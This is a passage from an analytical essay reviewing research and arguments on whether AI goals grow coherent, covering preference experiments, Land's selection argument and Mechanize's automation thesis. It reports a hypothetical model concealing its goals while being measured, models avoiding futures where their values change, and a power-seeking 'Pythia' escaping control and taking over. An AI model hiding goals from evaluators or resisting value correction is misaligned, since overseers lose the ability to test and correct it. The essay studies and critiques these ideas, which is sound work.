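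In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined similar problems in surveys that compare a model's values with those of human cultures. They asked whether the results reflect the model or merely the survey's design, and whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* partly address the concern about design for two models, but they don't show that the preferences extend to new cases.

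Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from the least attractive to the most. A set about a new medicine might run from slight relief of symptoms to a complete cure. If a model prefers the medicine to an unrelated outcome, it should also prefer a better medicine to that outcome. Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 such sets after an audit and had the models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A set passed against a given statement if the model chose each version at least as often as every worse one. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning (working through the question in writing before answering).

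| Model, from smallest to largest | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The pass rates are hard to interpret by themselves. The test is strict, because a set fails if the model chooses a better version 9 times out of 20 and a worse one 10 times. But a set passes if every version loses every time, which shows very little about the model's values. Comparing the models is more informative. The middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, so consistency did not simply increase with size.

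Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not seem to come from a model's underlying capability. Their results show this more clearly for size than for capability in general, because reasoning, which raised the pass rate in all three cases, usually makes a model more capable too.

Newer models still do well on the original test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to some of the choices seven recent models made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices on average. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 93.6 per cent, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4 per cent. Because nearly every model scores about 94 per cent, the test can no longer show much about the effect of capability.

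A model can also satisfy some conditions of rational choice and fail others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied how models choose between investment portfolios. Between 95.7 and 100 per cent of the sets of three portfolios it checked were free of cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how someone chooses between the first two. Some also failed to treat two identical portfolios alike.

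### Doing the chosen task

In most of these studies, models say which outcome they would prefer but never receive it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. The models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They chose between questions from Quora, between pieces of professional work, and between short and long versions of the same exercise. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, which avoids the question of whether the models feel anything.

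More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. This is better evidence than another survey would be, because each choice affected what the model did next. But several models strongly favoured an option for its position, either first or second, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for this statistically. They also cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, without warning the models. They mention a study of similar choices by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that found only moderate coherence.

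The models avoided tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than creative work of the same length. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them preferred questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since it often rewards models for doing tedious tasks. If they are right, a model can become more consistent without getting closer to the objective its makers intended.

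Consistent preferences may also have little effect on behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between utility and behaviour.

### Consistent and scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently models act by giving them the same task many times. They separated errors into bias and variance. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has bias, while one that gives a different reading each time has variance. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of it "error-incoherence".

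Suppose that a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.12. Its total error is 0.16, and 75 per cent of that comes from variance. A better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.06. Its total error is 0.07, and 86 per cent of that comes from variance. The better model makes smaller errors of both kinds, but it counts as more incoherent because its squared bias is a quarter of the first model's, while its variance is half.

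Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about AI safety. In one example, they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They picked this example because the answers varied so much. A machine with Omohundro's drive for self-preservation would presumably have given the same answer each time.

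In every setting, errors were more scattered on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same task. Errors were more scattered in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, although both were about equally successful.

The effect of model size depended on how difficult the questions were. As Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), their errors on easy questions became less scattered. On the hardest questions, the scattered share of errors stayed the same or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Larger models were more accurate on all groups of questions.

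Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

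Averaging can reduce scattered errors. The average of four independent answers has a quarter of the variance of one answer and the same bias. In the first example above, this would cut the variance from 0.12 to 0.03 and the scattered share from 75 to 43 per cent. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file. Allowing models more reasoning also reduced the scattered share slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

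Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that their tasks all had clear targets, and worry that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective.

### Objections to the measure

The blogger RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure does not match what people normally mean by incoherence. Under this measure, a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely incoherent, even though it rarely makes mistakes and might still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the measure could treat random play as incoherent even in games where it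 is the best strategy, such as rock, paper, scissors.

On the software tasks, a model can score worse on this measure by improving. If a model's code passes a particular test in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the error on that test is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The scattered share, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore *p*. A model that passes the test 24 times out of 30 scores 80 per cent, which is worse than the 0 scored by a model that never passes it.

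The researchers replied in the same discussion that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and they revised their blog post. They still argued that scattered errors would be safer, because a model's unwanted goals would then differ from one attempt to the next. They also said that AI companies work to reduce total error without specifically trying to change how it divides into bias and variance.

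RobertM also disputed the claim about size, arguing that in most of the experiments the scattered share of errors stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The researchers replied that the relationship is complex, but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered. This weaker claim fits the data, and it still counts against the idea that models steadily approach perfect consistency as they become more capable.

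The result about length holds up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of a question's possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, long attempts would give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

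### Aims that last

None of these experiments followed a model's aims for weeks or months. The closest test, in *Utility Engineering*, measured GPT-4o-mini's utilities at ten points as text about a software problem filled its prompt, and the utilities hardly changed. This is some evidence of stability, but reading a long document is very different from managing a project for a year.

Mazeika and colleagues also gave models descriptions of futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to avoid futures with large reversals more than smaller models did, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that machines would protect their utility functions. But the models were again choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show present models resisting changes to their values.

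Another of their results suggests that more capable models may be less consistent over time. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. The choices of more capable models fitted hyperbolic discounting more closely. In this pattern, also common in humans, the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose that an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.1*m*, where *m* is the delay in months. It values $1,500 in six months at about $938, so it takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, it values the $1,000 at about $455 and the $1,500 at about $536, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. After a year, it changes its mind and takes the $1,000. The experiment did not test for such reversals, but a model that really discounted in this way would be prone to them.

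### From these models to future ones

As of October 2026, none of the models in these experiments is at the frontier. The models Hägele and colleagues used in the summer of 2025 had been released earlier that year and are now several generations old. The models in *Utility Engineering* are even older. GPT-5.4, the most capable model that Wang and colleagues tested, is much more recent, but OpenAI has since released stronger models.

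Some critics think that future systems will be more consistent because developers need them to be. Participants in the discussion of RobertM's post point out that companies are trying to build models that can complete longer and longer tasks, an ability METR measures, and that long projects require some consistency over time. A comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay that inspired the experiments, adds that less coherent systems will struggle to compete in the marketplace. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but customers pay for finished work, so a company gains little from removing an inconsistency that never affects that work, as with Bales's company board.

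One of the *Hot Mess* researchers defended extrapolation by noting that measurements of total error in small systems have often predicted the performance of much larger ones. The split of error between bias and variance has no comparable record, and it changed in different directions in different experiments. Comparisons between existing models also can't isolate the effect of capability, because companies change their training data and methods as they make models more capable. A new training method could produce much more consistent agents, or very capable agents whose goals vary with the situation.

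Testing may also become harder. RobertM raised the possibility of a model that conceals its goals and behaves well while researchers are measuring it. Such a model would show little bias or variance in the tests, so researchers could not infer its goals from either.

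## Nick Land's argument that competition selects for intelligence alone

Omohundro expected self-improving machines to become equally rational while keeping the goals they started with. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks competition would determine their goals too. On his blog, Xenosystems, he argued that minds seeking only to become more intelligent would eventually outcompete all others. He also welcomed this outcome.

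His argument covers economies as well as machines. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that one idea had guided all his work for twenty years, namely that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end. He saw a close parallel between researchers who want safeguards against AI and people who want political control of markets, since both try to restrain a self-organising system. The argument on his blog relies only on competition, although the word "teleological" suggests a purpose behind history.

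### How means become ends

Land begins with the drives that Omohundro expected in nearly all advanced machines, such as self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources. He claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in the blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*), whereas most writers treat them as means to some further goal. His evidence is that, in nature, everything wanted for its own sake began as a means to something else and then grew out of proportion. For example, our ancestors who enjoyed sweet fruit got more energy from their food, and now people enjoy sweets whether or not they need the energy.

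Land then argues that intelligence is the means that improves all other means. A sharper claw helps an animal hunt, but intelligence helps it hunt, find shelter, make weapons better than claws and, eventually, find better ways of thinking. He concludes that a mind that puts intelligence first will outgrow any mind that uses intelligence for something else. The winners then compete with each other on the same terms, which leads to intelligence that works only on increasing itself.

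*The Selfish Machine* separates two easily confused arguments. The first is instrumental convergence, as in Bostrom's account, which leaves machines' final goals as varied as before. The second is that natural selection will act on AI systems, whatever they plan. Land's argument depends on natural selection to eliminate goals other than intelligence.

Land's claim about nature helps explain how new goals appear, but it doesn't by itself show that they will merge into one. Even if every human value began as a means to survival, people now value many different things as ends, including music, friendship and sugar. Once a means has become an end, people also pursue it when it no longer serves its original purpose, which is why they eat sweets that harm them.

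In another Xenosystems post, "Stupid Monsters", Land argued that a goal imposed from outside cannot control a mind that thinks for itself. Large brains appeared only in the last few million years, and he took the long delay as a sign that genes could hardly control such minds. But brains use a lot of energy, so most animals may have done better without bigger ones. Land also argued that nothing thinks unless something drives it to think. This seems right, but the drive can come from a goal other than thinking, as when a student studies only to pass an exam.

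### The running cost of a fixed goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) is the strongest recent version of Land's argument, partly because it concedes so much. It accepts that a highly intelligent machine could want nothing but paperclips, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly and ignore it. It does not promise that the future will be safe for humans. It argues that simple fixed goals will not last among machines that compete and rewrite themselves in a complex world, because such goals are a burden to maintain and machines that have them will fall behind.

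A paperclip maximiser would have to learn enough science and strategy to defeat everybody else, while keeping its concept of a paperclip as its picture of the world changed. It would have to go on wanting paperclips after discovering that the desire was an accident of training. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive but alter its goal, and still fend off rivals that pursue power directly.

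Every competitor has to learn science and fend off rivals, so neither task puts the paperclip maximiser at a special disadvantage. The maximiser also has to retain its concept of a paperclip. Physics describes particles and fields, so a machine that represents the world in terms of physics needs some way to tell which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. But a machine that pursues intelligence has the same problem, and possibly a worse one, because people agree much more about what a paperclip is than about what intelligence is.

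Discovering where a desire came from need not weaken it either. Parents who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children don't usually love them less. The remaining task, refusing useful changes, is the most plausible source of disadvantage. If a redesign would double a machine's speed but corrupt its goal, a machine that protects its goal will reject the redesign. A machine that protected no goal would have the widest choice of redesigns, but it wouldn't reliably seek intelligence.

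Even a slightly slower growth rate could decide the outcome if it lasted long enough. Suppose two populations of machines start at the same size. The first pursues intelligence for its own sake and grows by 10 per cent a period. The second aims to make paperclips, and keeping this goal slows its growth to 9 per cent. The ratio of the first population to the second rises by a factor of 1.10/1.09, or about 1.0092, each period. After 500 periods the ratio is about 96, so the first population makes up about 99 per cent of the total.

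Suppose that the second population pursues growth only as a means. It puts off making paperclips and invests everything in growth until its rivals are no longer a threat. If keeping the goal takes no resources, it also grows by 10 per cent, and the two populations are still equal after 500 periods or 5 million. Similarly, if two company owners reinvest all their profits at the same return, their companies will grow equally fast, even if one owner loves business and the other plans to leave the money to a hospital. Competition cannot select between motives that lead to the same behaviour, so the argument depends entirely on the resources needed to keep the goal over time.

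For competition to eliminate the second population, preserving its goal also has to use enough computing power, and the amount has to grow with the population. If it lowers growth from 10 to 9.9 per cent a period, the populations' shares after 500 periods are about 61 and 39 per cent, and the first takes about 5,000 periods to become 96 times as large as the second. A fixed amount would hardly matter. Suppose that each population starts with 100 units of computing power and grows by 10 per cent a period, but that the second uses one unit a period to preserve its goal, however large it becomes. Its size then falls towards 90 per cent of the first population's, but never below that. Storing a definition of "paperclip" might take a fixed amount of computing power. Checking every new machine for changes to its goal would take more as the population grew, and that could eliminate the second population.

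Yudkowsky's thought experiment involves a mind that makes paperclips because aliens pay it to. He acknowledges that a mind that simply wants paperclips would be less capable than the paid one if it could go on wanting them only by failing to notice how pointless they are. It would then need a defect in its self-knowledge that the paid mind could do without. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* relies on a similar assumption when it says that a conquering paperclip maximiser would have to be oblivious to the origin of its goal. But the maximiser could notice the origin and not mind, because to find paperclips pointless it would have to judge them by some standard other than their number.

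The essay's main evidence is the history of human goals. An urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status led them to rockets and abstract mathematics. This is good evidence that simple drives become broader in intelligent animals, but poor evidence that they converge on intelligence, since the essay's own examples of human interests include monasteries, animal welfare, fictional characters and Las Vegas.

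The essay lists findings that would count against its argument. One would be that more capable models keep their literal training targets even as their concepts change. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence. The experiments on the consistency of language models tested neither, because they did not track training targets as a model's concepts changed or make models compete.

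### What competition rewards

Competition rewards survival and growth, and it rewards intelligence only when intelligence contributes to them. Suppose that machines that spend 30 per cent of their resources on thinking grow by 10 per cent a period, while machines that spend half grow by only 9 per cent because they have less left for building. Machines that value intelligence for its own sake might well choose to spend half. If the two groups started with equal numbers, the machines that spend 30 per cent would outnumber them by 96 to 1 after 500 periods. Valuing intelligence for its own sake would then be a fixed goal that slows growth.

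Intelligence may not always win, even when it requires few resources. A reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well. Programs can replicate using almost no resources and copy useful features from each other, so competition between them might favour vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs over a few highly intelligent ones. Someone replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Perhaps we could, but humans have long fought mosquitoes and bacteria with only partial success, despite being far more intelligent.

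Writers who start from the same premise also disagree about which goal would survive. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* claims that the only real goal of any agent is to exist in a competitive world. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which calls Land's end state Pythia, says that the goal is power. Machines that wanted existence, power or intelligence might all act in much the same way while they were competing, but differently after a complete victory. A machine that wanted only to exist could stop growing once it was safe, while one that wanted intelligence would carry on. Since selection acts on what machines do while they compete, it does little to predict what they would do afterwards.

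### Goals that change without converging

Land treats evidence that intelligence changes goals as support for his single end state. The AI theorist Jessica Taylor accepts that intelligence changes goals but denies that all goals converge on one point, a position she calls the obliqueness thesis. On a graph of intelligence against goals, the orthogonality thesis treats the two as independent, at right angles to each other, while Land describes a diagonal along which they rise together. Taylor thinks the relationship lies at some angle in between.

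One of her arguments is that agents describe their goals in terms of what they think exists. A woman whose greatest wish is to save her soul might come to believe that there are no souls. She could then decide that she had really wanted to be a good person, or to be remembered, or she could give up the wish altogether. Her new belief forces her to change the goal but doesn't determine how.

Taylor also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking only at its choices. Suppose Ann thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and −4 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 1 and she takes it. Beth thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but she cares half as much as Ann about anything that happens in the rain. The umbrella is worth 3 to her if it rains and −4 if it doesn't, so its expected value is two thirds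 and she takes it too. Beth's expected value is two thirds of Ann's for every possible action, so they always make the same choice.

If thinking changes beliefs, and no observer can say which part of an agent's behaviour comes from its beliefs rather than its values, it is hard to be sure that its values stay fixed. This argument is weaker than the first, because a designer could store beliefs and values separately in a machine. But separate storage might not be enough. If a simple module scores possible futures while the rest of the machine becomes much more intelligent, the rest may develop drives of its own and find ways to bypass the module, much as humans use contraception to bypass a drive that evolution gave them.

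Her argument against convergence uses logical induction, a method for estimating how likely mathematical statements are to be true. Computer programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets whenever it finds a proof. Over time, the market's estimates become consistent with each other. But some statements can't be proved or disproved, and the estimates for these can end up at almost any probability. More thinking therefore improves the estimates without bringing every such market to the same answer. AIXI led to a similar conclusion, since two ideal agents with different priors could disagree for ever.

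Obliqueness is compatible with a strong tendency towards certain goals. Taylor roughly guesses that the true angle is only about three degrees from Land's diagonal, though she says it is unclear what the angle would measure. Even a small angle can matter over a long distance, since a ship three degrees off course is about 52 miles from its intended route after 1,000 miles.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites Taylor with approval but goes further, claiming that the changes have a direction. Her arguments don't show this, so the essay bases the claim on competition. The argument from competition again requires that keeping any goal other than intelligence be a disadvantage.

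### An end to competition

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander agrees with Land that competition can destroy everything people value, but hopes to stop this kind of competition, which he calls Moloch. If one shop opens on Sundays, for example, it takes customers from the others until they open too, and then all the shops have lost a day off without gaining customers. Alexander thought that machines would design better machines so quickly that one of them might get far ahead of the rest of civilisation and permanently suppress all competition. If that machine was on humanity's side, it could end Moloch.

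Such a machine would be a singleton, and the selection model does not apply to it because the model compares the growth rates of competing populations. A singleton could also have a very bad goal. A paperclip maximiser would have to beat its rivals only once, rather than keep up with them for ever. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this scenario the strongest objection to its argument and accepts that it could happen.

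The essay replies that a singleton would still need intelligence after its victory to repair itself, manage a solar system, control its own descendants, watch for new threats and prepare for dangers it couldn't fully predict. But a singleton could need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake, just as a government that needs a large army to defend its borders can still value peace. The singleton could also reduce its need for intelligence by preventing anyone else from building powerful machines.

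A better reply, from the Pythia post, is that competition could continue inside the singleton. A large mind would contain parts that act somewhat like separate agents, and the parts that gained influence would spread at the expense of the others, like cancer cells in a body. This would bring selection back even without an outside rival.

The post nevertheless denies that this must end in Pythia, which it describes as a power seeker that values only its own increase. It accepts that Pythia may be the strongest attractor among possible minds, but suggests that a singleton with good values could be metastable, meaning that it could last an extremely long time without being permanent. Such a machine could check itself for changes in its values and restore an earlier version if it found any. An immune system does something similar when it keeps an infection under control for a lifetime.

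Suppose a machine keeps several copies of its goals and regularly corrects them by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage between checks, at least two of three copies will be damaged about 3 times in a million. With seven copies, the chance that a majority will be damaged is about 35 in a trillion. A few more copies would make an accidental change unlikely even over billions of years. But the damage would not be independent if an intelligent part of the machine set out to change every copy at once, which is the kind of threat the post presents as most serious.

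The post therefore argues that escape is possible but difficult. It describes present methods of training AI as far from sufficient, and argues that any weakness in a machine's values could eventually let Pythia take over. If the post is right, the end state depends on what people build before they lose control of the competition, a form of path dependence that Land's forecast does not allow for.

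### The will to think

Land also argued that people should want intelligence to increase without limit, whatever happens to their present values. He called this the will to think. His argument adapts a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see what he would do after taking it. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi much more intelligent, but it may also change his values in ways he cannot predict, and only someone who has taken the pill could think those changes through.

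Land thinks the choice depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence to guide us to do the right thing, and he believes we cannot consistently say that we do. If Gandhi refuses the pill because of his present values, he is relying on a judgement that a more intelligent version of himself might find mistaken. Land adds that those who refuse will lose in the long run to those who accept.

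The first part of this argument has some merit. People who never question their values cannot discover that they are wrong, and many of us are glad we no longer hold the values we had at fifteen. Taylor draws the modest conclusion that people should think about what matters and give more trust to the values they would have after reflection, but she considers Land overconfident.

Gandhi has more choices than Land allows. He could look for another way to become more intelligent that was less likely to change his values, or try to work out beforehand which changes he would consider improvements. Thinking about our values also differs from taking the pill, because we can examine each reason for a change before we accept it.

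Whether Gandhi should trust the more intelligent version of himself depends on what the extra intelligence does. If it helps him discover moral truths, he has a reason to trust that version. If it only makes him better at getting what he wants, which is the narrow sense of "intelligence" that Bostrom uses, it gives him no reason to trust any new wants that come with it. Similarly, a lawyer's brilliance gives the opposing party no reason to adopt the lawyer's aims. Land therefore can't settle the question by pointing to how powerful the new Gandhi would be.

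The warning that those who refuse will lose is another forecast, and Hume's objection applies to it. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) also denies that what is destined is therefore justified. *Of Machines and Monkeys* argues that if nature contains all the purposes there are, as Land believes, no higher purpose obliges anyone to choose intelligence, and people are free to choose human happiness. It adds that if there are purposes beyond nature, Land has not shown that intelligence is one of them.

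The Pythia post accepts much of Land's forecast but opposes the outcome he welcomes. It predicts that Pythia will kill everyone on Earth and use up the planet and then the Sun, and it calls for people to steer away from this. Land regards such objections as expressions of human fear. Fear would not be evidence against his forecast, but not wanting everyone to die is a good reason not to welcome the outcome.

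*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds a claim about value that Land's forecast lacks, suggesting that a universe without humans could still be valuable if its minds produced understanding, beauty and new kinds of thought. Many people could accept this claim, but the selection argument gives them little reason to expect such minds. If competition is harsh enough to eliminate paperclip-making because it slows the makers down, it will also eliminate beauty wherever beauty gives no competitive advantage.

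## The Mechanize argument that full automation is already determined

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that competition between companies and countries has already decided much of the future, whereas Land expected competition between machines to decide it. They think AI will eventually do virtually every job, whatever anyone chooses now, and that people should welcome this and speed it up.

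Barnett and colleagues argue that each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, so technologies form a tree that people discover rather than design. Separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and societies that have never met develop similar technologies. From this they conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They also argue that people can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot give it up for good.

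Barnett and colleagues believe AI that replaces workers is such a technology. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They therefore expect countries that reject AI to fall far behind. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop.

The valley floor in this comparison stands for an automated economy, not a perfect optimiser. Its machines could belong to thousands of owners with conflicting aims. The machines would have to outcompete human workers, but they could do that without making the best possible choices.

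The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. A company that needs engineers has an obvious reason to tell them that somebody will do this work with or without them. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Aluminium and the telephone

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design on the same day. If Hall or Bell had died in childhood, the world would probably still have had aluminium and telephones at about the time it did. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton,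 who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

But Hall and Héroult could draw on the same chemistry and the same recent progress in generating electricity, so their inventions are not two independent tests of whether technology follows a fixed course. The coincidence shows that progress did not depend on either man, but not that it would have taken the same course in a world with different laws, schools or prices.

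A list of discoveries also leaves out everything that nobody discovered. Suppose 100 useful inventions were possible in some century, two people independently made each of 40, and nobody made the other 60. Every invention on the list would be a multiple discovery, even though most of the possible inventions were missing.

The telephone would have been invented without Bell, but it was not inevitable that he would own it. On the day he and Gray both filed, Bell's application was the fifth entry in the records and Gray's was the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent.

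Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people brought this technology forward through choices that did not maximise profit. Google published the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. This is a good reply to the claim that technologies arrive almost spontaneously, but it is less effective against the claim that they arrive eventually, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can hasten them. Drago has a business interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to help individuals compete with automation.

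### Roads without carts

Isolated societies are better evidence because they could not copy each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities with street grids, money, monumental buildings, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. This is strong evidence that large farming societies tend to solve some problems in similar ways.

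The list is selective, however. It omits, for example, that the Spanish had ships that could cross an ocean and the Aztecs did not. Broad categories such as "money" and "bureaucracy" also make societies look more alike than they would in a detailed description.

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that different civilisations developed independently. The historian David Nye, reviewing an earlier book on inevitable technology in American Scientist (2011), asked why the Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas had failed to develop it. Drago more accurately notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one more than 60 miles long, but had no carts. The Incas carried goods on llamas.

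Some historians think the Aztecs didn't build carts because they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts. If the historians are right, the case fits the view that incentives guide technology, since a cart is worth less without an ox. But it would also mean that the same invention can transform one society and be used only in toys in another. The cars in Mexico City today don't show that the Aztecs would have built carts on their own, because wheeled transport came to Mexico from Europe.

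### Why an urn can settle anywhere

Even if every society made the same basic inventions, they might use them to build very different societies. In 1980 East and West Germany both had power stations, cars and television, but the two countries differed in ownership, prices and policing. Barnett and colleagues point out that vertebrates and cephalopods evolved similar eyes independently. Yet an octopus and an owl live very different lives with those eyes, and Drago adds that spiders have eight eyes.

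A standard example in probability theory shows that a process can settle down without its end point being fixed in advance. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first ball is red half the time. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance that the second ball is also red is 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four.

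The pattern continues, so after 998 draws, when the urn holds 1,000 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 999 is equally likely. By then another draw changes the red share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share settles in every run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who watched one urn settle at 83 per cent red might conclude that a law of nature required that share. Running a second urn would probably correct the mistake, but we cannot rerun history to test whether its outcome was required.

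The economist Brian Arthur studied similar processes in markets where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If buyers have different tastes, a few early sales can give one technology a lead that its rival never overcomes. But if one option is better for every buyer at the moment of choosing, chance makes no difference. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and 1 more for each earlier buyer of A, while technology B is worth 6 to its first buyer and 2 more for each earlier buyer of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A worth 11 to the second buyer while B is still worth 6, so every later buyer chooses A too.

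Yet the eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, and would have got 26 from B if the first ten people had bought B. The outcome is inevitable when people choose one at a time, and it leaves every buyer after the fifth worse off. It is also easy to change, since subsidies of 5 for the first buyer of B, 3 for the second and 1 for the third would make everyone choose B.

Drago thinks something like this happened with renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and its price fell as manufacturers made more of it. He hopes the same can happen with AI tools that help people work. He wants developers to start now, because ordinary people will have little money to spend on them once machines have taken their jobs.

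Drago admits that he can't guarantee success, and AI that works without human help has improved quickly since he wrote. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits by proposing one, receiving an automatic score and trying again, with no human input between rounds. A person who only helped with each round would have slowed it down, which supports Barnett and colleagues' point about cleaning robots. But robots need metal, electricity and repairs, so they will replace cleaners only where they cost less. Some customers, such as parents choosing a nanny, may also want a human at almost any price.

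### Technologies that people gave up

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent cases of people rejecting a technology. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, but they point out that coal, gas and rivers can also generate electricity. They say human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a large competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

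Both explanations are reasonable, but they narrow the claim to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages and no good substitute. Drago objects that nobody can test the narrower claim, because people can always say afterwards that a rejected technology wasn't decisive. Its defenders can make it testable by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as Barnett and colleagues do with AI. But they then have few past cases to support their forecast.

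Mechanize offers four such cases: nuclear weapons, the printing press, British industrial machinery and strong encryption. In the last three, governments tried to control something that already existed and that others could copy. Their failure shows that technology can escape such controls, but not that people could never agree to leave something unbuilt. Some controls last a long time even when fortunes are at stake, as when China kept the secret of making silk from the West for centuries.

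Nuclear weapons best support Barnett and colleagues' argument, because several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But most countries that could build them have not, although some of these rely on an ally's weapons. The world also has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s.

### When competition decides

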